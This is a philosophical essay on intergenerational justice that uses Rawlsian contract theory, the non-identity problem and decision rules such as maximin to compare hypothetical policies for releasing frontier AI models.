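In 2015 Sterba extended the right to welfare to future generations and concluded that people today should use no more resources than they need for a decent life. Using more for luxuries, he argued, would probably leave later people unable to meet their basic needs. He allowed an exception if someone finds a technological fix, such as a way to make everything we need out of sand or sunlight.

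Sterba's original argument is harder to extend to future generations. The guard at the barn interfered with a hungry man, but nobody can stop a person who does not yet exist from taking grain. The nearest equivalent is someone who eats all the grain before the hungry man is born, and Sterba would still count that as harming him.

In *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, Narveson denies that we owe future people anything. He hopes they will flourish, but he distinguishes what is good to do from what a government may force people to do. He argues that future people exist only because of what we do, that we cannot make agreements with them, and that they can do nothing for us. He also thinks duties to them are unnecessary, since most people look after their children, who will look after theirs. If someone set out to harm future people, those of us who care about them could object on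 our own behalf.

Narveson also thinks later people have a great advantage over us because they will know far more. If someone plants a time bomb today that is set to go off after their death, its intended victims may have learned how to disarm it by then. He concludes that if a danger is growing so slowly that the world looks much the same from one year to the next, we should only research it. Acting now would be sure to impose costs on people alive today, many of them poor, to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

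This is a reasonable warning against expensive guesses, but it depends on later knowledge being enough to solve the problem. People who understand a problem perfectly may still be unable to undo it cheaply. Narveson's main example is climate change, where carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and later generations would have to remove it or live with it. Similarly, understanding a model better does not bring back copies of its weights once they are published. Narveson also makes an exception for harms that will clearly affect people soon, and some AI dangers, such as cyberattacks, could arrive within months.

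Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, takes a position between Sterba's and Narveson's. Floris holds that distant future people already have rights because they are "expected persons", meaning people who are sufficiently likely to exist. Suppose we could limit the worst effects of climate change but spend the money on trivial benefits for ourselves. Floris argues that we would wrong the people of two thousand years from now as soon as we made this choice, even if an intervening generation solved the problem and those people never suffered from it. If so, we cannot excuse planting Narveson's bomb by hoping that somebody will disarm it.

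But Floris thinks these rights are weaker than ours. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, just as an opportunity to educate children matters only because educating them does, and Floris infers that people alive now have a higher moral status. When the interests are equally important, the living come first, so if the climate money could feed malnourished people today, we should feed them. A future person's basic rights can still outweigh a minor right of ours.

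The step from "matters only because" to "has a lower status" is doubtful. Someone harmed in 2150 will be as real then as we are now, and Floris agrees that her status then will equal ours today. A trustee who did not know when her client would live would have no reason to accept a lower status for later people. The trustee might accept a discount for the chance that her client will never exist, but that would adjust for uncertainty and has nothing to do with status.

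### Restrictions spread over time

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has dealt with a conflict between present and future liberty. The country's 2019 climate law required it to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030, but said little about the years after that. Several groups of mostly young people complained to the court, which ruled in March 2021 that the law was partly unconstitutional.

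The court started with how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit while doing its share to limit global warming. Expert advisers had estimated this at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, and the law allowed the country to use up most of it by 2030. Nearly everything people do still causes some emissions, so once that amount was almost used up, the government would have to abruptly restrict almost every kind of freedom. The court held that basic rights protect freedom over time, so the legislature may not spare people now by leaving drastic restrictions for later. It gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out what would happen after 2030. Parliament acted within months and also raised the 2030 target to 65%.

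The judges held that future generations have no basic rights yet, although the state has a duty to protect them. They based the ruling on the freedom of living complainants who would probably still be alive after 2030. This is close to Hubin's view that we owe our duties *regarding* future people to our contemporaries. The court did not apply the argument about freedom to complainants who lived in Bangladesh and Nepal, because Germany's future restrictions would not bind them.

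The ruling suggests an answer to people who defend Rule A on the grounds that it restricts nobody. If dangerous models spread freely now, a later government might be able to protect people only by monitoring their computer use or controlling who can buy laboratory supplies. People could then have less negative liberty over a lifetime under Rule A than under Rule B.

A serious weakness of the analogy is that nobody can calculate a budget for AI releases. The German court could rely on an uncertain estimate in tonnes and be fairly sure that exceeding it would do harm. A government that restricts AI now to spare people harsher restrictions later relies on a much vaguer forecast. The ruling also doesn't support putting the whole burden on the present generation, because the judges wanted the state to spread it fairly over time.

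### What saving means for AI

Rawls was thinking mainly of capital when he wrote about saving. AI may make later people much richer, so a shortage of capital is not the obvious danger, but they could lose the ability to correct or reverse what we decide. With AI, just savings could therefore mean preserving that ability.

Leaving future generations free to choose how they use AI fits Rawls's aim of preserving just institutions, since people who cannot change an important decision do not fully govern themselves. It also makes sense because, although we can follow Sterba's advice about food, water and health, we have little idea what people in 2150 will think of AI. They may want to use it for everything or hardly at all, and if we leave the choice open, they can do either. Even Narveson's optimism supports this, because future people's greater knowledge will be most useful if they still have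 something to decide.

Because Rule A lets developers publish weights, later people would inherit the most technology and have the least control over it.

Rule B does better because its stages are reversible. But a release that is easy to reverse in its first month may be hard to reverse after thirty years. Suppose Ben's hospital lets a model read its scans and gradually stops training radiologists. His successors could switch the model off, but their patients would have nobody to read the scans. To protect later generations as well as present users, Rule B probably has to require essential services to keep some way of working without the model.

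Rule C seems to pass the test most easily because a later parliament could quickly repeal it, but the time lost is harder to recover. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and a model would help researchers cure it soon after release. If Rule C holds the model back for five years, about 500,000 people die whom the cure might have saved, and repealing the rule does nothing for them. Rule C is therefore open to a complaint by Bruno Prior, which Narveson quotes, that activists demand precautions against the harm that today's freedoms may do to future people, but none against the harm that today's constraints may do to present people.

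Delay also leaves later people worse off. If progress runs five years behind, people in 2150 will have the medicine they would otherwise have had in 2145. How much this matters for justice depends on what they go without. English thought that creating progress was not entirely a matter of justice, and under Rawls's principle nobody has to make later people richer once just institutions are secure. On those views, a delay in luxuries hardly matters. A delay in curing a disease matters much more if, like Sterba, we think later people have a right to meet their basic needs. AI might even help provide the technological fix he mentions, in which case a very long ban could cause the shortages he wants us to prevent.

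A short delay would do little harm to a client living in 2150, while an irreversible mistake could harm her greatly. For a client who is ill today, a few months may matter more than anything that happens in the next century. A trustee who does not know which of them she represents has reason to accept Rule B's delay for testing, and to worry that under Rule C the scientists might still be arguing in 2150. But even a short delay affects when some people meet and have children. After more than a century of such changes, the client born in 2150 under Rule B would almost certainly be a different person from the one born under Rule C.

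## When the choice decides who will exist

Suppose Congress adopts Rule A, and a developer publishes the weights of a model that reads medical scans very well. Dina is training as a radiologist in Lyon. She expects hospitals to need fewer radiologists, so she moves to Montreal to retrain and has a daughter with a man she meets there. Under Rule B, the developer would have released the model a year later and only as a service. Dina would have finished her training, stayed in Lyon and had a son with a colleague.

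Couples who stay together under both rules will mostly have different children too. A child conceived a few weeks later comes from a different egg and sperm and is a different person, as a sibling would be. When these children grow up, they have children with people who would otherwise have had children with someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission estimate that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, a programme that sends students abroad for part of their degree. A widely used AI model would affect far more lives than a student exchange. Within a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed under the other rule.

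Eva is born in 2150 in the world of Rule A. Criminals still run copies of old models, and every few months an attack closes her hospital or cuts off her water. Her life is still worth living. Under Rule B such attacks would have been rare, but Eva would never have been born, so she can't say that the release made her worse off. Neither can anyone else her age. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The problem doesn't arise for people who are already alive when Congress chooses, so Ben's present patients can still complain that Rule A makes them worse off.

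In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks and kills thousands of people. These people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so he has harmed them. A government's risky energy policy could cause an identical leak, but the policy also changes who is born, so its victims would never have existed without it. They would then seem to have no complaint, although they die in the same way as the technician's victims.

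The political scientist Thomas Schwartz accepted this kind of conclusion and argued that we have no obligation to keep up the quality of life in the distant future. He assumed that we can be required to adopt a policy only if we owe it to someone in particular. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, notes that Schwartz's only argument for this assumption was that he could not see how it could be otherwise. Most philosophers would rather give up the assumption. A contract theorist can't easily give it up, because an agreement is always between one party and another.

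### Parties who do not know which people they are

Jeffrey Reiman argued in 2007 that the original position can deal with the problem. Parties behind the veil do not know who they are, so none of them has a stake in being Eva rather than whoever would have been born instead. They care only about the condition they will live in, and choose the rule that makes it better. On this view, Eva cannot appeal to the fact that she owes her existence to Rule A, just as Amara cannot appeal to her shares.

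Reiman's argument works only if the parties are sure to exist. Finneron-Burns (2015), in *What We Owe to Future People*, attributes to him the view that the parties include only people who do or will exist, since people who never exist have no interests. She objects that the parties' choice would then determine who the parties are, as it would in an assembly of all generations. Suppose they choose a savings rule that requires investment in green energy. A man then meets his wife at a wind plant instead of meeting a different woman at a coal mine, so different children are born. The parties might choose a rule under which they would never be born.

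Trustees could avoid this difficulty if each represented whoever turns out to exist rather than a particular person. Finneron-Burns rejects this proposal because trustees do not have to live under the rules they choose, so they might take risks with other people's lives that they would not take with their own. If we stipulate that they are equally careful with both, she argues, they start to resemble the impartial observer whose approval Rawls refused to use as a standard of justice.

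This objection is stronger against trustees as an interpretation of Rawls than against using trustees at all. Trustees for small children also do not live under the rules they choose for the children. A trustee for "whoever is alive in 2150" can compare Eva's water supply with that of the person who would have lived under Rule B, and has a clear reason to prefer Rule B.

Reiman's approach can show that Rule B is the fairer rule for whoever lives in 2150, but it doesn't give Eva a complaint of her own. The real Eva knows who she is and may be glad that Congress chose the other rule. The approach also works smoothly only if the same number of people will exist under each rule.

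### Duties to whoever fits a description

Another way to answer Schwartz is to deny that we owe our duties to particular people. Partridge (1998), in *Should We Seek a Better Future?*, points out that I should not leave broken glass on a beach, even if I have no idea who will walk there. I owe this duty to anyone who fits the description "barefoot user of that beach". Partridge grants that no particular person in the distant future will be better off because of our efforts, but he denies that this frees us from improving the conditions in which people will live, whoever they turn out to be.

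The beach example, like Sterba's examples of duties to strangers, does not quite cover Eva's case, because the walker who cuts her foot would have been better off if I had picked up the glass.

Rahul Kumar developed a similar idea within T. M. Scanlon's version of contract theory, which has no veil of ignorance. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. We find out what people could reasonably reject by considering the reasons anyone in a certain position would have. Kumar compares this to working out what employers owe employees. We can do that without knowing who the employees are, and an employer who breaks the rules wrongs whoever holds the job. In the same way, a rule could be reasonably rejected from the standpoint of a future person, and Eva is wronged because she is one. Finneron-Burns also defends this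 reply.

The reply works only if there is an objection from the standpoint that Eva, as an individual, seems to lack. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the standpoint and argues that both fail.

A type has no interests, and reasons always belong to somebody, which is a problem for the reading on which the objection belongs to the type "future person". Scanlon used standpoints mainly because we can't find out what every individual has reason to want. Martin thinks that if a particular employee's interests turned out to be very different from those we had ascribed to employees in general, we should go by her actual interests.

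On the other reading, Eva herself objects that the rule is bad for people of her type. But Scanlon's theory allows only personal reasons, not the claims of groups. It's hard to see how "this rule is bad for future people" can be a personal reason for Eva when the rule isn't bad for her.

Kumar's partial defence is that people can be wronged without being made worse off. An employer who illegally withholds a week's wages wrongs a worker even if she would have spent the money on a ticket for a train that crashed. But the employer could have paid her, whereas nobody could have given Eva the safer world of Rule B, because she would not have existed in it. Scanlon said only that it was not obvious to him that people in Eva's position have no objection, and that he had not worked out a view.

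### Agreeing to a bad bargain in order to exist

If someone could have asked Eva in advance, she would probably have accepted Rule A, with its attacks, in order to be born. So would everyone else in her world whose life is worth living. But the people born under Rule B would have accepted Rule B just as readily. Unanimous agreement among the people who exist because of a rule therefore does very little to justify it, since almost any rule would get that agreement.

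The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who agree to have a child and sell him into slavery under a contract that nobody can undo. The boy's life will be hard but worth living, and if his parents could have bargained with him beforehand, he might have given up his freedom in order to exist. The couple still do something terrible. As *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall 2011) presents it, Kavka's explanation is partly that everyone's life should reach a certain minimum and partly that the parents set unfair terms for the boy's existence, like someone who finds water in a drought and sells it at an extortionate price.

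The minimum fits well with Sterba's view that future people have a right to meet their basic needs. If Rule A leaves Eva without safe water, it violates that right, even though she would not have existed otherwise. We can harm people by putting them below a decent standard, even if they could not have had any other life.

But a minimum doesn't protect people from losses that leave them above it. Parfit imagined a policy of using up resources that leaves later people worse off than the different people who would otherwise have lived, but still much better off than we are. They can hardly claim a right to the higher standard those other people would have enjoyed. AI might well produce this kind of future. Suppose people today have lives worth 50 on some scale, and the people alive in 2150 will have lives worth 70 under Rule A or 90 under Rule B. Everyone is above the minimum, so the loss of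 20 under Rule A violates nobody's right to basic needs.

Rendall uses the second half of Kavka's explanation to cover such cases. He compares them to the case of a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation. The patient gains more than the doctor and would agree to the price, but the doctor still exploits her by taking more than a fair share. We could likewise exploit people in 2150 by taking easy benefits now and leaving them the risks, even though they are glad to be alive. This seems right, but it requires a view about what a fair share is. The parties were supposed to settle that by agreement, but here we need to know it already to judge whether an agreement is fair.

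### Why nobody has to create happy people

The same reasoning about complaints explains a common pair of beliefs about having children. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly throughout a short life, but few think a couple who could have a happy child are obliged to have one. McMahan calls this pair the Asymmetry.

One explanation is that an act is wrong only if it is bad for someone who ever lives. If the couple have the miserable child, that child will have a complaint, but if they don't have the happy child, nobody will have lost anything. Parfit (1982) discussed this explanation in *Future generations*, and Sterba (1987) attacked it.

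Sterba's main objection was that the explanation is circular. He asked why we should consider only people who will live, when Parfit had also described "Wide" principles that take account of people who might have lived. If the only reason to ignore possible people is that doing so yields the Asymmetry, ignoring them can't justify the Asymmetry.

In *A Reply to Sterba*, Parfit denies that he had claimed to explain the Asymmetry. He had argued that the explanation makes the non-identity problem insoluble, so we must give up one of the explanation's premises. He and Sterba therefore agree that the explanation fails, but for different reasons. Parfit accepts one version of the premise, that an act is wrong only if someone could justifiably blame the person who did it. But he calls this version trivial, because people who act wrongly can always blame themselves, and he rejects Sterba's view that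 it supports a duty to create people.

Parfit rejects the charge of circularity. He says theories like Scanlon's give independent reasons to think that a wrong act needs a victim. If our basic moral aim is to be able to justify our acts to other people, an act is wrong only if there is somebody to whom we can't justify it. A person could accept that for reasons unrelated to having children, and the Asymmetry would follow.

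Parfit seems to be right here, but his answer doesn't help contract theorists much. They can explain why nobody has to create happy people, but for the same reason they seem unable to condemn a policy that leaves Eva with a worse life than someone else would have had. Parfit still objects that an act can be wrong even if it is bad for no one. Kumar's reply matters because, if it worked, contract theorists could keep the Asymmetry and still condemn the policy. Eva would have a complaint because she exists and fits the description of a future person, whereas a happy child who is never born would fit no description and have no complaint.

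Sterba drew the opposite lesson. He thought the only option left was to accept that we have reason to create happy people, just as we have reason not to create miserable ones, and then to find a way to avoid the view's unwelcome consequences for population size. Parfit asked, "Why give up so easily?" Anyone who finds the Asymmetry plausible should keep looking for a better explanation of it.

Chappell's *Rethinking the Asymmetry* offers an explanation more favorable to Sterba's view. It holds that we have some moral reason to create happy people, but that acting on it usually demands a great deal, whereas avoiding the birth of a miserable child usually demands much less. That would explain why couples may remain childless, without implying that happy lives have no value. But it doesn't help a contract theorist, because creating happy people isn't something we owe to anybody on this account.

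### How many people there should be

In the cases so far, each rule produces different people but the same number of them. A release could also change how many people exist, for instance by making people richer, curing infertility or causing a disaster. The parties' choice then depends on whether they assume they will exist.

Take two small populations, and let 0 stand for a life that is no better or worse than never existing.

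| | People | Value of each life | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Large | 10 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

A party who knows that she will exist can expect a life worth 10 in Small and 3 in Large, so she chooses Small. She would always choose the option with the highest average, no matter how many other people get to live.

Now suppose she is one of 1,000 possible people and doesn't know whether she will be born. In Small she has 2 chances in 1,000 of a life worth 10, so her expected value is 2/1,000 × 10 = 0.02. In Large it is 10/1,000 × 3 = 0.03, so she chooses Large. Her expected value is always the total divided by 1,000, so she ranks populations by their totals. This leads her to accept very poor lives if there are enough of them. A population of 400 people whose lives are worth 0.1 each has a total of 40, which gives her 0.04, more than Small or Large. Parfit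 named this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

Kavka's *Rawls on average and total utility* (1975) is an early paper devoted to this choice in Rawls's method. Parfit thought neither assumption about the parties was acceptable. To show what is wrong with assuming that they will exist, he imagined two hells. In the first, 10 innocent people suffer agony for 50 years. In the second, 10 million people suffer the same agony for 50 years minus a day. Someone who is sure to be in whichever hell comes about would choose the second to save herself a day, even though it contains nearly 500 million years of agony in total and the first contains 500.

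Choosing by average happiness gives strange results for happy lives too. The handout *Derek Parfit's objections to John Rawls* describes a choice between 1,000 very happy people and a million who are each somewhat less happy. Parties who will exist either way must prefer the thousand, however small the difference in happiness.

Parfit also thought the assumption was biased. As Finneron-Burns explains, he compared it to choosing a principle that is bad for women while knowing that one will be a man. When the choice affects who will exist, the veil should hide from you that you will. But Parfit denied that this could be hidden, because although we can imagine a history in which we were never born, we can't suppose that we might turn out never to exist in the actual one. He concluded that the contract method doesn't apply to questions about how many people there should be.

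Some philosophers, including Hare, are more willing to include possible people among the parties. Brian Barry doubted that it makes sense to choose principles for the benefit of people most of whom will never exist. But he thought that if people who are never born don't count, this should be a conclusion of the argument, not a premise.

Even if the parties can imagine never existing, their choice depends heavily on how they treat risk. The calculation above assumed that they go by expected value. If they use maximin instead, they compare the worst life in each population, and any large population is likely to contain some people whose lives are worse than nothing. Suppose that one of the ten people in Large has a life worth –5. A party who goes by expected value would still choose Large, since its total is 9 × 3 – 5 = 22 and Small's is 20, but one who goes by maximin would rather never exist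 than risk –5. Finneron-Burns reports Tim Mulgan's argument that parties of this kind could choose either the largest possible population or nobody at all.

Rendall tries to avoid both by looking at proportions. His first suggestion is to minimise the share of people with miserable lives and then maximise the share with decent ones, but he gives a counterexample himself. Suppose that two of a man's four children are severely disabled, and he gets a pay rise. He could pay for care that would give one of the two a decent life, so that 3 out of 4 children (75%) have decent lives. Or he could have five more healthy children, so that 7 out of 9 do (78%). Under this principle, he should have the five children. Rendall therefore gives priority to people who already exist. That is sensible, but parties who do not know whether they already exist would need a reason to agree to it.

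### If nobody comes after

An empty world is the only outcome that no future person could complain about. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that prevents them from having children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they have all died. He asks whether this would be bad and whether these people would have acted wrongly.

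The case is hard for any theory that relies on agreement, because everyone alive actually agrees and no one else will ever exist to object.

People who count the loss of future lives will say that human extinction is very bad, even if one generation first gets a thousand years of longer lives, because history could have gone on for thousands of generations, with good lives in most of them. But it is hard for them to explain who has lost anything. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) discusses a third child whom the author could have had but never did. It would be odd to mourn that child as a victim, and the many billions of people who would have lived in later generations are like that child.

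Others count only what happens to people who exist at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Narveson's remark that we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". On this view, the long-lived generation has done nothing bad, since its members got what they wanted and nobody else ever existed to miss out. According to Roberts, antinatalists go further and hold that we are obliged to choose extinction even if later people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off. Parfit thought such a bleak view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, when most lives contained so much suffering, but he expected our successors to be able to prevent most of it.

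Contract theorists can locate the wrong of extinction in what it does to people already alive. If an attacker used an AI model to design a disease that killed everyone, each of about eight billion people would have the strongest possible objection to a rule that allowed it. Even people who died peacefully in a last generation might have lost something they cared about, such as a cure they had hoped others would finish or a language they had hoped their grandchildren would speak. None of this applies to Parfit's case, where everyone has weighed those losses and prefers the extra centuries.

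Finneron-Burns accepts that extinction might be bad but denies that it could be unjust to people who never exist, because there is nobody to whom it would be unjust. Any objection on their behalf would have to come from a part of morality other than justice.

Parfit's well-known example about nuclear war shows how much this leaves out. He compared a disaster that kills everyone with one that kills 99% of people, after which the survivors slowly rebuild. The two are equally bad for nearly everyone alive, so the complaints of the living are only slightly stronger in the first case. Someone who counts future lives will think the first is far worse, because it also prevents every later generation. A contract theorist has ample reason to forbid both, but the parties can't cite the loss of later generations as a reason to treat the first as so much worse, because none of them could have that complaint.

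## Working out which restriction the parties would choose

The parties have to choose between Rule A (no special restriction), Rule B (release in reversible stages after an independent test) and Rule C (no release until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it). They can't choose sensibly without knowing something about AI. But the more they know, the better they can calculate who is likely to win and lose, and the veil of ignorance was supposed to stop them from exploiting that knowledge.

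### How much the parties should know

R. M. Hare thought Rawls's veil hid more than it needed to. As Sterba describes it, Hare's "economical veil" hides only who each party is and when she lives. The parties know the whole course of history, the present condition of their society and as many general facts as they like. Hare thought hiding these two facts was enough to make the parties impartial, since a party who doesn't know whether she is Amara the shareholder or Ben the hospital manager can't favour either of them.

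Sterba objects that parties who know this much can work out the odds. If they see that denying a small minority its basic needs would benefit everyone else, they may accept the small chance of belonging to that minority. Suppose an untested release would make 98 people out of 100 better off by 2 points on some scale and the other two, whose hospital it exposes to attack, worse off by 70. The average gain is (98 × 2 – 2 × 70)/100 = 0.56 points. A party who knows these figures and decides by the average will accept the release, even though two people would lose their medical care while the rest would get only a slightly better assistant. Behind Rawls's thicker veil, the parties could not estimate their chances with any confidence, and Sterba thinks they would secure a high minimum for everyone.

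The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason for a thick veil. Behind a thin one, the parties would have to take people's preferences as they are, even when unjust institutions produced them, and so give weight to racist preferences that people acquired in a segregated society. What people want from AI also depends on present arrangements. For example, someone may want a new model mainly because her employer already expects her to use one.

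The thick veil has a serious drawback here, though. Parties who don't know whether testers can detect dangerous abilities can't tell whether Rule B would protect anyone. If they don't know what models can do for medicine, they can't tell what people would lose under Rule C.

A compromise seems possible, because Sterba objects to parties knowing their own chances of ending up in the minority, not to their knowing about technology. The parties could know everything there is to know about AI, including the best estimates of how likely each rule is to end in disaster, without knowing how many people are developers, users or bystanders. They would know that a release endangers some people's hospital, but not whether those people are 2% of the population or 60%. This makes it harder for a majority to gamble with a minority's needs, but a party could still guess the numbers and gamble anyway, depending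 on how she deals with risk.

### Maximin or expected value

Rawls argued that the parties would use maximin. In the encyclopedia's account, this means choosing as if an enemy were going to assign you your place in society.

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar imagined choice in the 1950s, before Rawls did, and thought the idea was good but maximin was the wrong rule for it. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only if she flies there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York however unlikely a crash is, and by the same reasoning she could never cross a street.

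Harsanyi's alternative is to maximize expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the parties have no idea which position they will occupy, he has them treat every position as equally likely, so they choose whatever gives people the best lives on average. He argued that maximin leads to good choices only when maximizing expected value would lead to much the same ones.

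He also attacked what maximin implies for justice. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, even though it would do the healthier patient far more good. A similar choice could arise with AI if a restriction made the worst-off person very slightly safer but kept a cure from everyone else.

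Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule, but thought the original position was an exception. The encyclopedia illustrates this by adapting one of his examples. With numbers filled in, one lottery ticket pays either nothing or $100, and another pays either one cent or $1. Choosing the second ticket would normally be silly, but not if you will die without that cent. The parties are in a similar position because they choose once, permanently, and everything they care about is at stake. Rawls denied that this makes them timid, because even a party who turns out to love gambling would want to protect her freedom to gamble.

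This defence applies only partly to AI. A legislature that chooses Rule A can repeal it next year, so that choice is less final than the choice of a constitution's principles. But developers may be unable to undo releases they make in the meantime, especially if they publish weights. The parties therefore have good reason to be cautious about irreversible outcomes, and much less reason to use maximin for ordinary losses such as a delayed product.

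Another rule, minimax regret, tries to limit how much worse a choice could turn out than the best available alternative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would do some harm in any case. If the lake's death counts as –12 and the chemical's side effects as –5, the possible results are:

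| | Chemical saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | –5 | –5 | –17 |
| Do nothing | –12 | 0 | –12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then –12, compared with –17 if the chemical is added. Minimax regret favors adding the chemical, because that can turn out at most 5 points worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 points worse than adding it. Under minimax regret, the parties would at least count a cure delayed by Rule C as a loss. But the rule can also select the option whose worst outcome is worse, as it does for the lake.

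Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree because they start from different moral ideals, though people often mistake the dispute for a technical one about decision theory. Rawls excludes probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's equal chances represent an impersonal view that adds up everyone's welfare. If Moehler is right, we can't work out what the parties would choose from rationality alone. We first have to decide which ideal they should represent, and Amara could reasonably ask why it should be one that goes against her.

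### A precautionary test

A precautionary principle tells people to guard against serious harm before science has settled whether it will happen. Critics complain that such principles are either empty or absurdly strict, because almost anything might do harm. Gardiner (2004) proposes to avoid both problems by applying the principle only where Rawls thought maximin made sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the conditions in a later version of his test:

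- People do not know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are very insecure.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner's main example is climate change. Some of its possible effects are catastrophic, and nobody knows how likely the abrupt ones are. Estimates at the time put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2% of world production, so he thought one could say that people care little about what they would give up compared with a catastrophe.

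*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture our intuitions about caution better than any single principle does. Parties who accepted this might compare practices such as testing and staged release without asking whether a general principle requires them. But they would still need to know when the benefits of such practices outweigh the drawbacks, and Gardiner's conditions are useful for that.

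### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Estimates of the risk from AI are unreliable. In September 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. The same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in spring 2025, argues that such probabilities have no sound basis and should not guide policy.

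The parties need to know how much a rule on releases would change the overall risk, so even a reliable estimate of that risk would not be enough. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 25% under each of the three rules has no reason to give up anything for Rule B.

Testing has not settled how much biological risk AI models pose. When Anthropic (2026) explained a policy change in February 2026, it reported that its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such studies are finished.

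Whether the parties care little about the potential gains depends on which rules they compare. Rule A's main advantage over Rule B is that people get new models somewhat earlier, and most of them could do without that. But Rule B could bring a cure for a disease years earlier than Rule C, and a party who might have the disease can hardly say she cares little about that.

Maximin needs an option that guarantees an acceptable minimum. Rawls could say that his two principles guaranteed everyone a tolerable life, but none of the three rules does. Rule A could lead to an attack that shuts down hospitals across a country. Under Rule B, testers may miss a dangerous ability. Rule C lets companies build dangerous models as long as they don't release them, and somebody could steal one.

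Even without exact probabilities, a party can still use the idea behind Gardiner's test if she knows that disaster is less likely under one rule than another. This is a weaker reason for caution, because she is reducing a danger rather than removing it, and at some point a further reduction will not be worth what she must give up for it.

A threat can meet the requirement of being realistic without being probable. The encyclopedia describes an account by David Resnik on which a threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, even if it is very unlikely. Attacks that use a model to exploit software flaws easily count as plausible. Human extinction is much more disputed, but the parties don't need to settle that dispute to have a reason for testing models before release.

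The test supports choosing Rule B over Rule A fairly well, but it supports choosing Rule C over Rule B much less, because the people harmed by a long ban could lose so much.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The first is that when we can't assign exact probabilities, we should choose as if they were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve more weight in themselves. Better evidence about AI would weaken only the first reason. This fits Rawls's later view, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that ignorance of probabilities plays a minor part in his argument for maximin, and that the acceptable minimum and the unacceptable alternatives matter more.

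### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parties' choice depends on how they reason and who they are. The scale measures how good people's lives are expected to be if there is no catastrophe.

| | Developer | User | Non-user | Future person | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 95 | 80 | 55 | 85 | 5% |
| Rule B | 85 | 75 | 55 | 85 | 1% |
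| Rule C | 70 | 65 | 50 | 84 | 0.5% |

A catastrophe leaves every living person at 10 and every future person at 0, which stands for never being born. The parties don't know how many developers, users and non-users there are, so they treat these three positions as equally likely.

Suppose first that only living people are parties. Under Rule A, their average without a catastrophe is (95 + 80 + 55)/3 = 76.7. The 5% chance of ending up at 10 lowers their expected value to 0.95 × 76.7 + 0.05 × 10 = 73.3. The same calculation gives 71.1 for Rule B and 61.4 for Rule C, so the parties choose Rule A, because its larger benefits to developers and users outweigh the extra risk.

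For a future person, the expected value is 0.95 × 85 = 80.8 under Rule A, 84.2 under Rule B and 83.6 under Rule C. Rule A is therefore about 2.3 points better than Rule B for a living party and 3.4 points worse for a future one. Rule B becomes better than Rule A on average once future people make up more than about 40% of the parties, since 2.3/(2.3 + 3.4) = 0.40.

| How the parties choose | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Result |
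|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, living people only | 73.3 | 71.1 | 61.4 | A |
| Expected value, half future people | 77.0 | 77.6 | 72.5 | B |
| Expected value, 90% future people | 80.0 | 82.8 | 81.4 | B |
| Worst possible outcome, with future people as parties | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Expected value for the worst-placed person | 52.8 | 54.6 | 49.8 | B |
| Chance of falling below 40 | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | B, if the limit is 1% |

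Future people favour Rule B only if a catastrophe that prevents their birth counts as a loss to them. Someone who thinks the never-born have no complaint will count a future person's life only in the cases where that person is born. The life is then worth 85 under either rule, so future people are indifferent between the rules. Living people still prefer Rule A, so Rule A wins however many future people there are, as long as some of the parties are living.

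A party who is sure only that she will exist at some time reasons differently. If a catastrophe happens, everybody who ever exists is already alive, so she would be one of the people at 10. She prefers Rule B to Rule A once future people would make up more than about 43% of everyone in a world without a catastrophe. "Not counting the never-born" can therefore mean two things that lead to different choices.

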